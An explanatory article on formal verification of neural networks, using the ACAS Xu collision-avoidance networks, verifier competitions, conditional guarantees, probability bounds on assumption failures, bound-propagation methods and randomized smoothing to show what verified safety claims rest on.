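# Formal verification of AI systems: what its guarantees depend on and how often they could fail

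## What it means to verify an AI system

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement. Engineers have long applied it to computer chips, software and aircraft controllers. Researchers now also apply it to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data rather than from instructions a person wrote. A proof can cover infinitely many situations at once, which testing cannot do. But its guarantee holds only if the stated requirement is the right one, the program that checked the proof is correct, and the system in use is the one the proof describes.

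### A network that advises aircraft

The most studied example is ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the position, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft (the "intruder") to advise its own aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or to report "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is necessary. The system looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified aircraft computers could hold it. An early prototype therefore replaced the table with 45 small neural networks that together need less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers as input and computes a score for each of the five advisories, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

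Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, set out to prove ten properties of these networks. The third is that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft. To prove this, they had to turn each phrase into numbers. They defined "directly ahead" as a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet and a bearing within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of the nose. They defined "towards" as a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians (exactly head-on is π), with the two aircraft flying at no less than 980 and 960 feet per second. Their program, also called Reluplex, proved the property for all 42 networks they tried it on, in a little under eight hours of computing.

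"Verified" here means that no combination of five numbers within those ranges gives "clear of conflict" the lowest score. This is a strong guarantee about the networks but a narrow one about aircraft. At the stated speeds the gap closes at roughly 1,940 feet per second or more, so two aircraft at the same altitude would meet in under a second, and a turn of three degrees per second can barely change their paths in that time. The property does not cover an intruder 2,000 feet away, or where the aircraft goes after it receives the advice.

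Bak and Tran (2022) took up that last question, the one that matters to a passenger or an air traffic controller, in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They added equations of motion and had the networks give new advice every second. Their assumptions favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, and an intruder that flies straight on at constant speed. They counted any approach within 500 feet at the same altitude as a collision. Their search usually found one in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into that path. These results don't contradict the earlier proof, because the aircraft can still collide even if the networks have the proven property.

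### Inputs, answers and two virtues of a verifier

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a system meets a specification. It needs three inputs. The first is the system itself, here the weights of a network. The second is a description of the environment. Katz and colleagues described it only as ranges for five numbers, while Bak and Tran included the flight of both aircraft. The third is the specification, also called the property, which states mathematically what the system must or must not do.

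The verifier then returns yes, no or unknown. A "yes" means it has found a proof. A "no" normally comes with a counterexample, an input on which the property fails. "Unknown" means it ran out of time or its method was too coarse to decide.

Katz and colleagues obtained proofs, counterexamples and timeouts. Their first property limits the "clear of conflict" score when the intruder is distant and slow. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks and ran out of time on the other four. Their second property says that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score under similar conditions, and Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 of 36 networks. These were later judged acceptable behaviour, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advice. A counterexample can therefore reveal a fault in the specification rather than in the system.

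A verifier is sound if it never confirms a false claim, and complete if it confirms every true claim within its scope. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "yes" is complete. Completeness only guarantees an answer given enough time, and Reluplex, which is complete in theory, still ran out of time.

### A proof compared with a test

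Before anyone proved anything about these networks, developers had tested collision avoidance logic in 1.5 million simulated encounters. To measure how much such a test would reveal, Bak and Tran ran one hundred batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same ideal assumptions as their proofs. With both aircraft at the same altitude, a batch turned up 17 collisions on average. With the aircraft at different altitudes and converging, the average was 0.07, or about seven collisions in 150 million runs, so at least 93 of the hundred batches found none. An engineer who ran a single batch of this second kind would very probably have seen no collisions, even though the system does steer aircraft into them. The random runs in the converging case also found no collision in which the system's own aircraft flew faster than 343 feet per second, while the systematic search found one at 964.

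Testing amounts to proof only when it covers every possible input, which requires a finite number of inputs. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) run networks for two simplified relatives of ACAS Xu on every point of a grid of inputs and store the correct advice wherever a network errs. In their best designs, the networks alone reproduce at least 97 percent of the original table, and the stored corrections bring the combined system into full agreement with it at the grid points. This guarantee does not extend to values between those points. They also note that, nearly a decade after Reluplex, formal proofs in this field have covered selected properties rather than a network's whole policy.

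A proof over a continuous range may apply only to a modified version of the system. When Bak and Tran restricted their aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, they proved that no collision occurs, checking 3.7 million cases in about half an hour. But the proof applies to a version that rounds its inputs to a grid before the networks run, so it does not show that the original system, which skips the rounding, is safe.

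### No answer and the wrong answer

A verifier can fail in two ways. Its result can be inconclusive, meaning that it neither proves nor refutes the claim, or it can be a false acceptance, meaning that the verifier accepts a false claim.

An inconclusive result causes delay and costs money, but the engineer knows the question is unsettled. She can allow more computing time, split the input range into smaller pieces, or refuse to approve the system. After a false acceptance, nobody has a reason to look further, and the faulty system enters service with the same paperwork as a safe one. False refutations are much less worrying, because anyone can check a refutation by running the network on the alleged counterexample, while a bare "yes" can't be checked this way.

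The yearly competition for neural network verifiers penalizes incorrect results heavily. Under the rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026), a correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and an incorrect result loses 150. A tool that guessed would gain on average only if it were right more than 15 times in 16. This deters careless guessing, but no aviation authority would accept an error rate of nearly 1 in 16.

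False acceptances are also hard to catch because the organisers generally do not know the true answer. When tools disagree, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool claiming it produces a valid counterexample. If no competitor finds one, a false "yes" earns the same 10 points as a correct one. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes SoundnessBench, a set of problems in which every claim is false and some of the counterexamples are deliberately difficult for standard attacks to find, so any "yes" probably means a bug. Across the main track that year, three of the seven tools had incorrect results (55, 5 and 2) under the strict rule for counterexamples. Those totals include missing counterexamples, so they are upper limits on the false acceptances that the organisers detected, and they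 do not measure undetected ones.

A sound method can give a false "yes", usually because the program that implements it differs from the method itself. Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex is sound when it computes with exact numbers. Their program used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, because exact arithmetic would have been at least ten times slower. They monitored the accumulated error and corrected it when it grew too large, but wrote that this "does not guarantee soundness".

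One remedy for bugs in a verifier is a certificate, a record of the proof that a separate, simpler program can check. A bug then does no harm as long as the checker catches the bad proof. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports experiments on ACAS Xu and five other sets of problems, using a version of the verifier Marabou that produces such proofs. These sets include every competition benchmark that this version could reasonably handle, but exclude many of the competition's larger networks. Kaulen and colleagues call mandatory proofs for "yes" answers a longer-term goal.

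Certificates shrink the trusted computing base, which is all the software and hardware whose failure could make a verified claim false without anyone noticing. Without a certificate, the base includes the entire verifier and every numerical library it uses. A certificate lets the checker take their place, but the checker and the machine it runs on must still be trusted.

### World model, specification, verifier

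For an AI system that acts in an open environment, describing the surroundings is a large task in itself. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of the system's surroundings and of how its actions affect them. The specification defines, in terms of that model, which effects are acceptable. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

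The framework includes a world model because a verifier needs one to relate a system's inputs to outcomes, rather than only to the system's outputs. In the aircraft case, Katz and colleagues related inputs to outputs, and Bak and Tran related them to outcomes. Under the framework, the model should cover every future effect that bears on the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution. A few equations suffice for two aircraft in straight flight, but researchers disagree about whether anyone can write an adequate model for a system that deals with people or an economy.

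In this framework, a "guarantee" can be weaker than a proof of perfect safety. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. The lower levels consist of testing, from improvised trials to automated searches for inputs that make the system fail. At levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every input if it ran forever, but a search of practical length gives little assurance. Level 8 adds a formula for how much remains uncovered at any moment. A level 9 verifier gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and a formal proof is the special case in which the bound is zero. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. In their view, strong guarantees begin at level 8.

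Researchers have computed probabilistic bounds of this kind for ACAS Xu. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) gives a method for computing lower and upper bounds on the probability of an unsafe output. The gap between the bounds is the probability of the inputs that the method could not classify as safe or unsafe, so a partly inconclusive analysis can still be useful. Both bounds depend on an assumed probability distribution over the inputs.

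Even when a proof bounds the probability of failure at zero, that bound holds only within the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to account for errors in the model. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, one should believe that the system will meet its specification with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Even with a flawless proof, an error probability of one in ten thousand per step gives a lower bound of about 90 percent over a thousand steps.

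### The links on which a verified claim rests

A claim that a running AI system is verified to be safe therefore depends on several links, and a break in any one of them can make the claim false:

- The specification and the world model must capture what people care about. The proof about head-on intruders was a proof about scores, and collisions lay outside it.
- The proof must be correct, so the verifier, or the checker that examines its certificate, must not have accepted a false claim.
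- The deployed system must be the one that the proof describes. An operator who proved the version with rounded inputs safe and then flew the version without rounding would have no guarantee.
- The hardware must execute the program as the proof assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the machines underneath.

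Only the second link is purely mathematical. The others need evidence about intentions, engineering and physical devices. Developers can bring this evidence together in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

Every link matters more with AI, because models now write proofs and code faster than people can read them. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that people don't need to read the proofs, only to understand the program that checks them, which can be a few hundred lines of human-written code. People would still have to read the specification, since a checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement.

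## How to state a guarantee that depends on verification

An engineer can make these dependencies visible by stating a conditional guarantee, which has the form "if assumptions A1, ..., An hold, the system satisfies the specification S". For example, S could be the ACAS Xu property that rules out "clear of conflict" for a head-on intruder. The assumptions are then that distance, speeds and angles lie within the stated ranges, that the sensors measure them correctly, that the aircraft runs the networks Katz and colleagues analysed, and that rounding in Reluplex did not lead to a false "yes". The rounding assumption is easy to forget because it concerns the verifier, not the aircraft.

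*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) describes such assumptions as the bridge between a model and the world. A proof establishes a property of a model and the data used to build it, but people want a property of the real system in its real environment. In the paper's formula, the real property follows if the model has the proven property and the assumption holds. For example, the assumption may be that readings in operation follow the same distribution as the data used for training and calibration. If they don't, the proof about the model is still correct, but it guarantees nothing about the real system.

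A review of 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 on physical systems controlled by software, such as cars and drones, extracted 423 assumptions. It counted a statement as an assumption only if it could turn out to be false. "The environment behaves reasonably" does not qualify, but "at most k of any m consecutive sensor readings go missing" does, since a log of the readings could show that it is false. Of the labels given to these assumptions, 53.8 percent concerned the model and only 8.5 percent concerned sensing or perception. Explicit assumptions about neural networks were rare, even for systems that contained one. Some papers may have included these conditions in a broader model, but a reader who wants to reuse the guarantee then has to identify them.

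### Contracts between components

Different companies often build the parts of a system, and each can verify only its own part. An assume-guarantee contract for one component is a pair (A, G), where A is what the component needs from its surroundings and G is what it does when A holds. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that issues refunds. The assumption is that a policy service supplies valid authorization information, and the guarantee is that the agent issues refunds only within the authorized limit. If the service supplies the wrong limit and the agent keeps to it, the agent has met its contract and the service is at fault. A customer's refund request belongs in the guarantee, because it triggers an obligation for the agent.

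Engineers can chain contracts when one component's guarantee is the next component's assumption. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) does this for emergency braking in a simulated car. The perception system estimates the distance to the car ahead to within a fixed error. If the estimate is below a danger threshold, the control system orders full braking. Full braking slows the car by a stated amount. A further proof shows that these contracts together keep the car at a safe distance.

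The perception system has three sensors and uses the middle of their three readings. The radar's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's manufacturer guarantees its accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned vision system, has no guarantee. It doesn't need one while the other two are within their rated conditions, because if two of the three readings are within the permitted error, the middle one must be too, however wrong the third is.

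Each component's guarantee must also be checked against the assumptions of the components that rely on it. If the perception system guarantees an error of at most two metres and the control proof assumes at most one, both proofs can be correct without establishing anything about the car. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that contracts are not enough if information changes meaning between components. For instance, one team might measure distance from the radar unit and another from the front bumper, while both write "distance" in their contracts.

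A contract also guarantees nothing when its assumption fails. Logically, "if A then G" is true whenever A is false, so an assumption that can never hold makes any guarantee provable.

### Adding up the ways an assumption can fail

Nobody is certain that every assumption holds, so a conditional guarantee does not yet tell a regulator how likely harm is. To get a probability, split the harmful cases into those in which all assumptions hold and those in which at least one fails:

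P(harm) = P(harm and all assumptions hold) + P(harm and at least one fails)

The last term cannot exceed the probability that at least one assumption fails, and that in turn cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities of failure. Therefore:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm and all assumptions hold) + P(A1 fails) + ... + P(An fails)

If a correct proof rules out harm under the assumptions, the first term is zero and only the sum remains.

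Suppose three assumptions fail with probabilities of 1, 2 and 0.5 percent. The chance that at least one fails is at most the sum, 3.5 percent, whether or not the failures are independent. It is exactly 3.5 percent if no two assumptions ever fail together, and 2 percent if they fail together as often as possible, as might happen when heavy rain disturbs several sensors at once. The sum counts joint failures more than once, so it can only overestimate the chance.

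If the three were independent, multiplying their chances of holding would give a 3.47 percent chance that at least one fails. Assuming independence therefore gains almost nothing when the probabilities of failure are small. The difference is also small in the earlier thousand-step example, where multiplication gives a lower bound of 90.5 percent and addition gives 90 percent.

Independence matters much more when a designer relies on redundancy. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if two redundant components each fail with probability 1/n, both fail with probability 1/n² only if their failures are independent. If rain disables both, the chance that both fail can be as high as 1/n.

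The sum bound is usually too pessimistic because it counts every failed assumption as harmful. With a long list of doubtful assumptions, the total can exceed one, which makes the bound useless. The bound also leaves out the risk from any assumption that nobody listed.

### What a "yes" is worth

One of the terms in the sum is the chance that the verifier accepted a false claim. To calculate it, one needs three numbers. Let p be the probability, before verification, that the claim is true. Let β be the rate at which the verifier accepts true claims and α the rate at which it accepts false ones. Bayes' rule then gives the formula that Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, derives for any process that checks candidate answers:

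P(true | accepted) = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

Suppose p = 0.9, β = 0.8 and α = 0.001, and there are 100,000 claims. The verifier accepts 72,000 of the 90,000 true claims and 10 of the 10,000 false ones. So 10 of the 72,010 accepted claims are false, or about 1.4 in 10,000. This is lower than α because most of the claims were true to begin with.

The calculation is simpler in odds. The odds that a claim is true start at 9 to 1, and a "yes" multiplies them by β/α, here 800, which gives 7,200 to 1. The starting odds matter as much as the verifier does. If only 1 percent of an AI model's claims are true, about 11 percent of the claims the same verifier accepts will be false. If a company publishes only its verifier's error rate, its customers can't tell how far to trust a "yes".

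Usually nobody knows α. With p and β as before, the share of false claims among the accepted ones changes as follows:

| α, the acceptance rate for false claims | False claims per 10,000 accepted |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 137 |
| 0.8 | 1,000 |

In the bottom row, the verifier accepts true and false claims equally often, so a "yes" leaves the chance that a claim is false at the original 10 percent. An upper limit on α gives an upper limit on the share of accepted claims that are false. Without a limit on α, a "yes" doesn't justify any particular figure, however impressive the verifier is.

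An engineer who is unsure about α should use its average over her beliefs rather than the value she thinks most likely. Suppose she is 90 percent sure that α is 0.001 and gives the remaining 10 percent to 0.1. The average is 0.0109, and about 15 in 10,000 accepted claims are then false, roughly ten times as many as if she had used 0.001.

Proving a method sound would make α zero, but only for a program that implements the method correctly. Vin and colleagues assign probability 1 to any contract whose proof Lean accepts, but their theorem is conditional on the checker being sound, which belongs on the list of assumptions. α also depends on which false claims people submit. It applies to a single submission, so someone who keeps revising a false claim until the verifier accepts it has a greater chance of success than α.

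### The failure rate and the doubt about it

Many guarantees contain two probabilities that readers confuse. The first, ε, is an upper bound on the system's failure rate in use, such as one failure in ten thousand emergencies. The second, the doubt δ, is the chance that this bound is wrong.

Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, show how to combine them. They treat probability as degree of belief. Suppose an expert believes with probability 1 − δ that the failure rate is below ε and will say nothing more precise. The most pessimistic reading puts the rate at ε if the expert is right and at 1, meaning certain failure, if the expert is wrong. The probability of failure on the next occasion is then less than:

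(1 − δ)ε + δ = ε + δ − εδ

With ε at one in ten thousand and δ at 1 percent, the result is about 1 percent, almost all of it from the expert's doubt about the bound. To get an overall figure of one in a thousand with the same ε, the expert would have to be at least 99.91 percent sure of the bound. Better evidence could therefore improve the result a great deal, while better engineering of the braking system would barely change it.

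People don't seem to make this adjustment naturally. Bloomfield and colleagues described a safety-critical system to 12 experts and asked them to judge its failure rate. Three doubters gave a very high rate. The main group was about 90 percent confident that the rate was below one in a hundred, but their beliefs as a whole implied an average rate of about one in a hundred.

One can add ε and δ if both refer to the same system and the same use of it, and if δ is a degree of belief that this particular bound is wrong. In N emergencies, the probability of at least one failure is at most Nε + δ, with δ added only once because the bound is either right or wrong for all of them. If ε is one in a million and δ is 1 percent, the probability of at least one failure in a thousand emergencies is at most 1.1 percent. Adding δ again for each emergency would give a total above one, which is meaningless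 as a probability.

When Vin and colleagues report a result at 99.8 percent confidence, they mean that their procedure, repeated many times, would give a correct bound at least 99.8 percent of the time. Readers can't treat the remaining 0.2 percent as the probability that this particular result is wrong without also judging how plausible the result was before the tests. Vin and colleagues get 99.8 percent by multiplying two confidence levels of 99.9 percent, which requires independent evidence. The sum bound, which adds the two 0.1 percent error rates, gives almost exactly the same figure without requiring independence.

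A written claim can easily omit δ. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, estimate how often a car's camera system detects an obstacle at different distances. They divide the distances into bins and the permitted doubt equally among the bins, so 99 percent confidence across 50 bins would need 99.98 percent in each. Their main theorem concludes that the true probability of safety lies in the computed interval, but leaves out the probability that this conclusion holds, which appears in the preceding lemma and the abstract. The lemma also assumes that the detection rate varies within each bin by no more than a fitted curve indicates, an assumption they describe as "largely upheld" in their case studies. Quoting only the theorem's conclusion would therefore overstate the result.

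The combined bound improves if a wrong ε does not mean certain failure. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) gives the example of an engineer who claims a rate of 10⁻⁷ and adds that, even if this is wrong, other facts support 10⁻⁴. With a 1 percent doubt about the main claim and no doubt about the backup, the bound drops from about 1 percent to about one in a million. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the backup is wrong too, the bound rises to about 11 in a million, still far below 1 percent. Strigini (2023) criticised the "current fiction that a verified claim is true". If verified claims were always true, the backup claim would be unnecessary, but regulators like to see one.

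### When the verifier gives no answer

In the example with 100,000 claims, 28 percent receive no "yes". What happens to those systems is part of the risk:

P(harm) = P(yes) × P(harm | yes) + P(not yes) × P(harm | not yes)

Suppose for simplicity that a false claim always leads to harm and a true one never does. The accepted systems then contribute 1 in 10,000 to the total risk. About 36 percent of the claims about the remaining systems are false, so the lack of a "yes" is evidence that a claim is false. If the company deploys the remaining systems too, the total risk is 10 percent, the same as without verification.

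If the company uses a fallback that causes harm 1 percent of the time, the total risk falls to about 0.29 percent, and 0.28 percentage points of that come from the fallback. A perfectly sound verifier would therefore hardly reduce the total. A verifier that accepted 95 percent of true claims instead of 80 percent would cut it roughly in half, because fewer systems would get inconclusive results and need the fallback.

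The simplest fallback is to refuse to act. This works for the refund agent, though it annoys the customer. It works badly for collision avoidance, because an aircraft without advice keeps flying towards the intruder. Asking a person instead takes time and attention, and in the head-on encounters described earlier the aircraft would meet in under a second.

Another option is to add a simpler controller that engineers can verify. In an arrangement called Simplex, a complex controller normally runs the system, and a simple trusted one takes over before the system reaches a state it can't recover from. A related device, called a shield, corrects individual unsafe actions. Vin and colleagues use one in a simulated car, where a small filter overrides the ordinary throttle controller and brakes fully when the measured distance is too short. Their Lean proof is about the filter and requires no contract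 for the throttle controller.

An assumption that held at first can also fail after deployment. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose monitors that check during operation whether the world model's assumptions hold, and a backup system that takes over if they don't. The backup meets a more restricted specification but relies on weaker assumptions about its surroundings. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) estimates the probability that each assumption currently holds and combines these estimates into a confidence that the guarantee applies. In two case studies, the combined monitors predicted safety violations. But a monitor can miss a failure, so the total chance of failure has to include the monitor's error rate.

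The risk of a fallback has to be estimated under the conditions in which it takes over. A backup controller that performs well on an average day may do much worse in the rain that disabled the main system, and its average record would then understate P(harm | not yes).

### Repairing a badly worded guarantee

After eight hours of simulation, Vin and colleagues obtain a lower bound of 94.59 percent for the car's safety property, at 99.8 percent confidence. Sensor guarantees covered 35 percent of the simulated situations, which left all the testing time for the other 65 percent. Without those guarantees, the same testing time gave only 91.55 percent. Suppose a manufacturer summarised the result like this:

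> Our emergency braking has been formally verified to prevent 94.59 percent of collisions.

Almost every part of this sentence is wrong. Formal proofs cover the filter, the middle-reading rule and several logical steps, while the rest of the evidence consists of tests and assumptions. The percentage refers to simulated runs in which the car keeps its distance, and many of those runs might have involved no collision even without the system. The figure is also a lower bound, and the confidence level is missing. A more accurate version would be:

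> In simulated traffic drawn from the stated scenarios, this version of the braking system keeps the required distance from the car ahead in at least 94.59 percent of runs. The method behind this figure gives a correct bound at least 99.8 percent of the time. We assume that the radar and laser meet their manufacturers' specifications, that the speedometer is accurate, that full braking slows the car by the stated amount at least 99 percent of the time, and that Lean accepted no false proof. When the measured distance is too short, the car brakes fully.

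The manufacturer would still have to state what the car does if it detects a faulty sensor, and how risky that response is. The repaired guarantee also does not cover real roads. Vin and colleagues acknowledge that their result is sound only for the simulated system, and their simulated camera reports the true distance plus a little random noise, so the tests did not include a vision network. To extend the guarantee to a road, the manufacturer would need to assume how closely the simulation matches it, and add the probability that this assumption is wrong to the sum.

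## Proving properties of a neural network

Every proof about a trained network establishes whether the output f(x) has a property P for every input x in a set D. The function f is the network with its weights fixed. In the aircraft example, D is a box formed by five ranges of numbers, and P holds when "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score. For an image classifier, D often contains every image that differs from a given photograph by at most ε in each pixel, and P holds when the label stays the same. Researchers call this second property local robustness.

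Verifiers usually turn P into an inequality. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) does this by adding a final layer that subtracts the score of each incorrect class from the score of the correct one. The network is robust on D if none of these differences is negative for any input in D. The verifier therefore has to find each output's minimum over D, or at least a proven lower bound on it. Finding a maximum is the same problem with the sign reversed.

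### Bounds worked out by hand

Most of the networks that people verify are built from ReLUs. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Take a network with one input and two hidden neurons:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1

Suppose an engineer must prove that y never exceeds 1.5. This is true because y is the absolute value of x and has a maximum of 1. Nobody can find such a simplification in a network with thousands of neurons, so verifiers compute bounds layer by layer.

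Interval propagation, the method that needs the least computation, sends ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If x lies between −1 and 1, so does −x, so each ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1, and their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is loose because the method treats the two neurons as independent. In fact, the first outputs 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = −1, so they can't both output 1 for the same input. In a deep network, this looseness builds up from layer to layer.

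Linear relaxation keeps track of the shared input. It encloses each ReLU between straight lines. On the range from −1 to 1, the line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) never dips below the ReLU, which gives:

ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2

When the verifier adds the two, x cancels and y ≤ 1 remains. The true maximum of y is 1, and the bound proves the claim. For a neuron whose input z ranges from l (negative) to u (positive), the upper line is u(z − l)/(u − l). CROWN, the best-known algorithm of this kind, starts at the output and substitutes such lines backwards until it has a bound that depends only on the network's input.

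The lower line can have any slope s between 0 and 1, because ReLU(x) ≥ sx for every such s. With slopes s and t for the two neurons, y ≥ (s − t)x. Equal slopes give y ≥ 0, which is the true minimum, while slopes of 1 and 0 give only y ≥ −1. CROWN picks the slopes by a simple rule, and its successor α-CROWN improves them by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights.

Other tools use a zonotope to track the input the two ReLUs share. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) describes a zonotope as the set of points reachable from a centre by moving along fixed directions, each by a limited amount. Here the zonotope bounds the first ReLU between x/2 and (x + 1)/2 and the second between −x/2 and (1 − x)/2. The x terms cancel when the bounds are added, so y lies between 0 and 1.

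### Splitting the problem

Straight-line bounds don't always give the exact answer. If the network is changed to w = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½), again with x between −1 and 1, the true maximum of w is 0.5, at x = ½. At that point, the upper line for the first ReLU is 0.75, and the lower line for the second is zero, whatever its slope. The upper bound on w therefore can't fall below 0.75, so the verifier would return "unknown" for the true claim that w stays under 0.6.

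Splitting the range at x = 0 fixes this. For negative x, both ReLUs output zero, so w is zero. For positive x, the first ReLU outputs x, and a slope of ½ for the second gives w ≤ x − (x − ½) = 0.5. Both halves meet the claim. The split also helps with the original network. For positive x, the second neuron is off, so y = x. For negative x, the first is off, so y = −x. Even plain intervals then give y ≤ 1.

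In branch and bound, the verifier first bounds the output over the whole of D. If the bound isn't good enough, it splits D and tries each piece. It discards the pieces it has proved and keeps splitting the others until none are left or it finds a counterexample. The verifier can split the range of an input, which works well for ACAS Xu with its five inputs. For images with thousands of pixels, it is usually better to split on a neuron, treating "on" and "off" as separate cases. β-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN, includes these on-or-off conditions in the linear bounds, so a graphics processor can handle many pieces at once.

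### Exact solvers and the cost in the worst case

Some verifiers use a general-purpose solver to look for a violation of the property. They give the solver the constraints that describe the network, combined with the negation of the property (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025, *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*). Any solution is a counterexample, and if there is no solution, the property holds.

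Reluplex, the program used for the earliest aircraft proofs, extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. It represents each ReLU with two variables, one for its input and one for its output. At first, these pairs can violate the ReLU rule. Reluplex then repairs them one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only if its pair keeps violating the rule. Its successor, Marabou, supports more kinds of network and can work on several cases in parallel.

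Mixed-integer programming gives each ReLU a variable d that must be 0 or 1. For the first neuron of the example, with output a, the constraints are:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ x, a ≤ d, a ≤ x + 1 − d

Setting d = 1 forces a = x, and setting d = 0 forces a = 0. If d may take any value between 0 and 1, adding the last two constraints gives a ≤ (x + 1)/2, the same line as before. The solver therefore starts from the linear relaxation and branches on d where it has to.

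All these methods can be very slow. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) on-off patterns. Most of these patterns never occur and a good bound removes many at once, but no known method avoids exponential running time on every network. Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, so a proposed counterexample is easy to check, but a fast way to find one in every case would also give a fast way to solve a large family of problems for which nobody knows one.

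The proof encodes a logic puzzle as a network. The puzzle asks for values of true and false that satisfy a list of clauses, such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃) equals 1 if that clause fails and 0 otherwise, and one output of the network sums these terms over all the clauses. Another output sums x − ReLU(2x − 1) over all the inputs, where each term is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. An input that makes both outputs zero is a solution to the puzzle, so a verifier that proves no such input exists has proved that the puzzle has no solution.

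Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark of 100 disguised puzzles of this sort, half of them solvable, with up to 100 variables each. The designer knows every answer in advance, so the benchmark also helps detect faulty verifiers. In 2026, four tools answered all 100 correctly. NP-completeness evidently doesn't make every instance hard, and it is little help in predicting how long a particular aircraft network will take to verify.

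### What a certificate contains

Other people can check a "yes" only if it comes with a certificate, which a counterexample doesn't need. For the small network, the certificate refuting y > 1.5 lists three facts: y is the sum of the two neurons, the first is at most (x + 1)/2, and the second is at most (1 − x)/2. It also gives each fact a weight, which here is 1. The checker computes the weighted sum and gets y ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1.5. This check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the weights.

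By Farkas' lemma, such weights exist whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution. A branch-and-bound proof therefore becomes a tree with a list of weights at the end of each branch. The checker confirms that the branches cover all of D, that each straight line bounds its ReLU, and that every weighted sum gives a contradiction. Each step is simple, but a search that ends in a million pieces leaves a million lists to store and check. This is one reason proof-producing tools have handled smaller networks than the fastest verifiers.

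### Randomized smoothing

Another approach, randomized smoothing, provides probabilistic guarantees and doesn't depend on the network's internals. It builds a new classifier g from the network f. To label an image, g makes many copies, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of each copy, runs f on the noisy copies, and returns the most frequent label.

Suppose f says "stop sign" on a share p of all possible noisy copies, with p above one half. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that g then keeps this label for every image within the radius

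R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The argument asks which f would lose its label soonest as the image moves. The worst case is an f that divides the space of images with a flat boundary. If the "stop sign" side contains a share p of the noise, the boundary lies exactly σΦ⁻¹(p) from the image. An image that has moved that far sits on the boundary, where only half of its noisy copies still get the label.

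Nobody can compute p exactly, so the method estimates it from samples. Suppose the network classifies all 1,000 noisy copies as "stop sign". If p were below α^(1/1000), the probability of this result would be below α. Setting α = 0.001 therefore gives 99.9 percent confidence that p is at least 0.9931. With σ = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the radius is about 0.62. If the network classified 100,000 copies and labeled them all "stop sign", the radius would rise only to about 0.95.

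This α is an upper limit on the rate at which the procedure accepts a false claim. Calculating how strongly a "yes" supports the claim requires that rate, which is usually unknown, but here the engineer chooses the limit. The limit applies to each image separately, so with α = 0.001, up to ten of 10,000 certified images could, on average, have a radius that is too large.

The method works for a network of any size because it only requires running the network, f. However, the guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, g, and not f, so a company that certifies g but deploys f to save computing time has no guarantee. The noise also tends to make the labels less accurate, and g has to run f many times for each answer.

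### The 2026 competition

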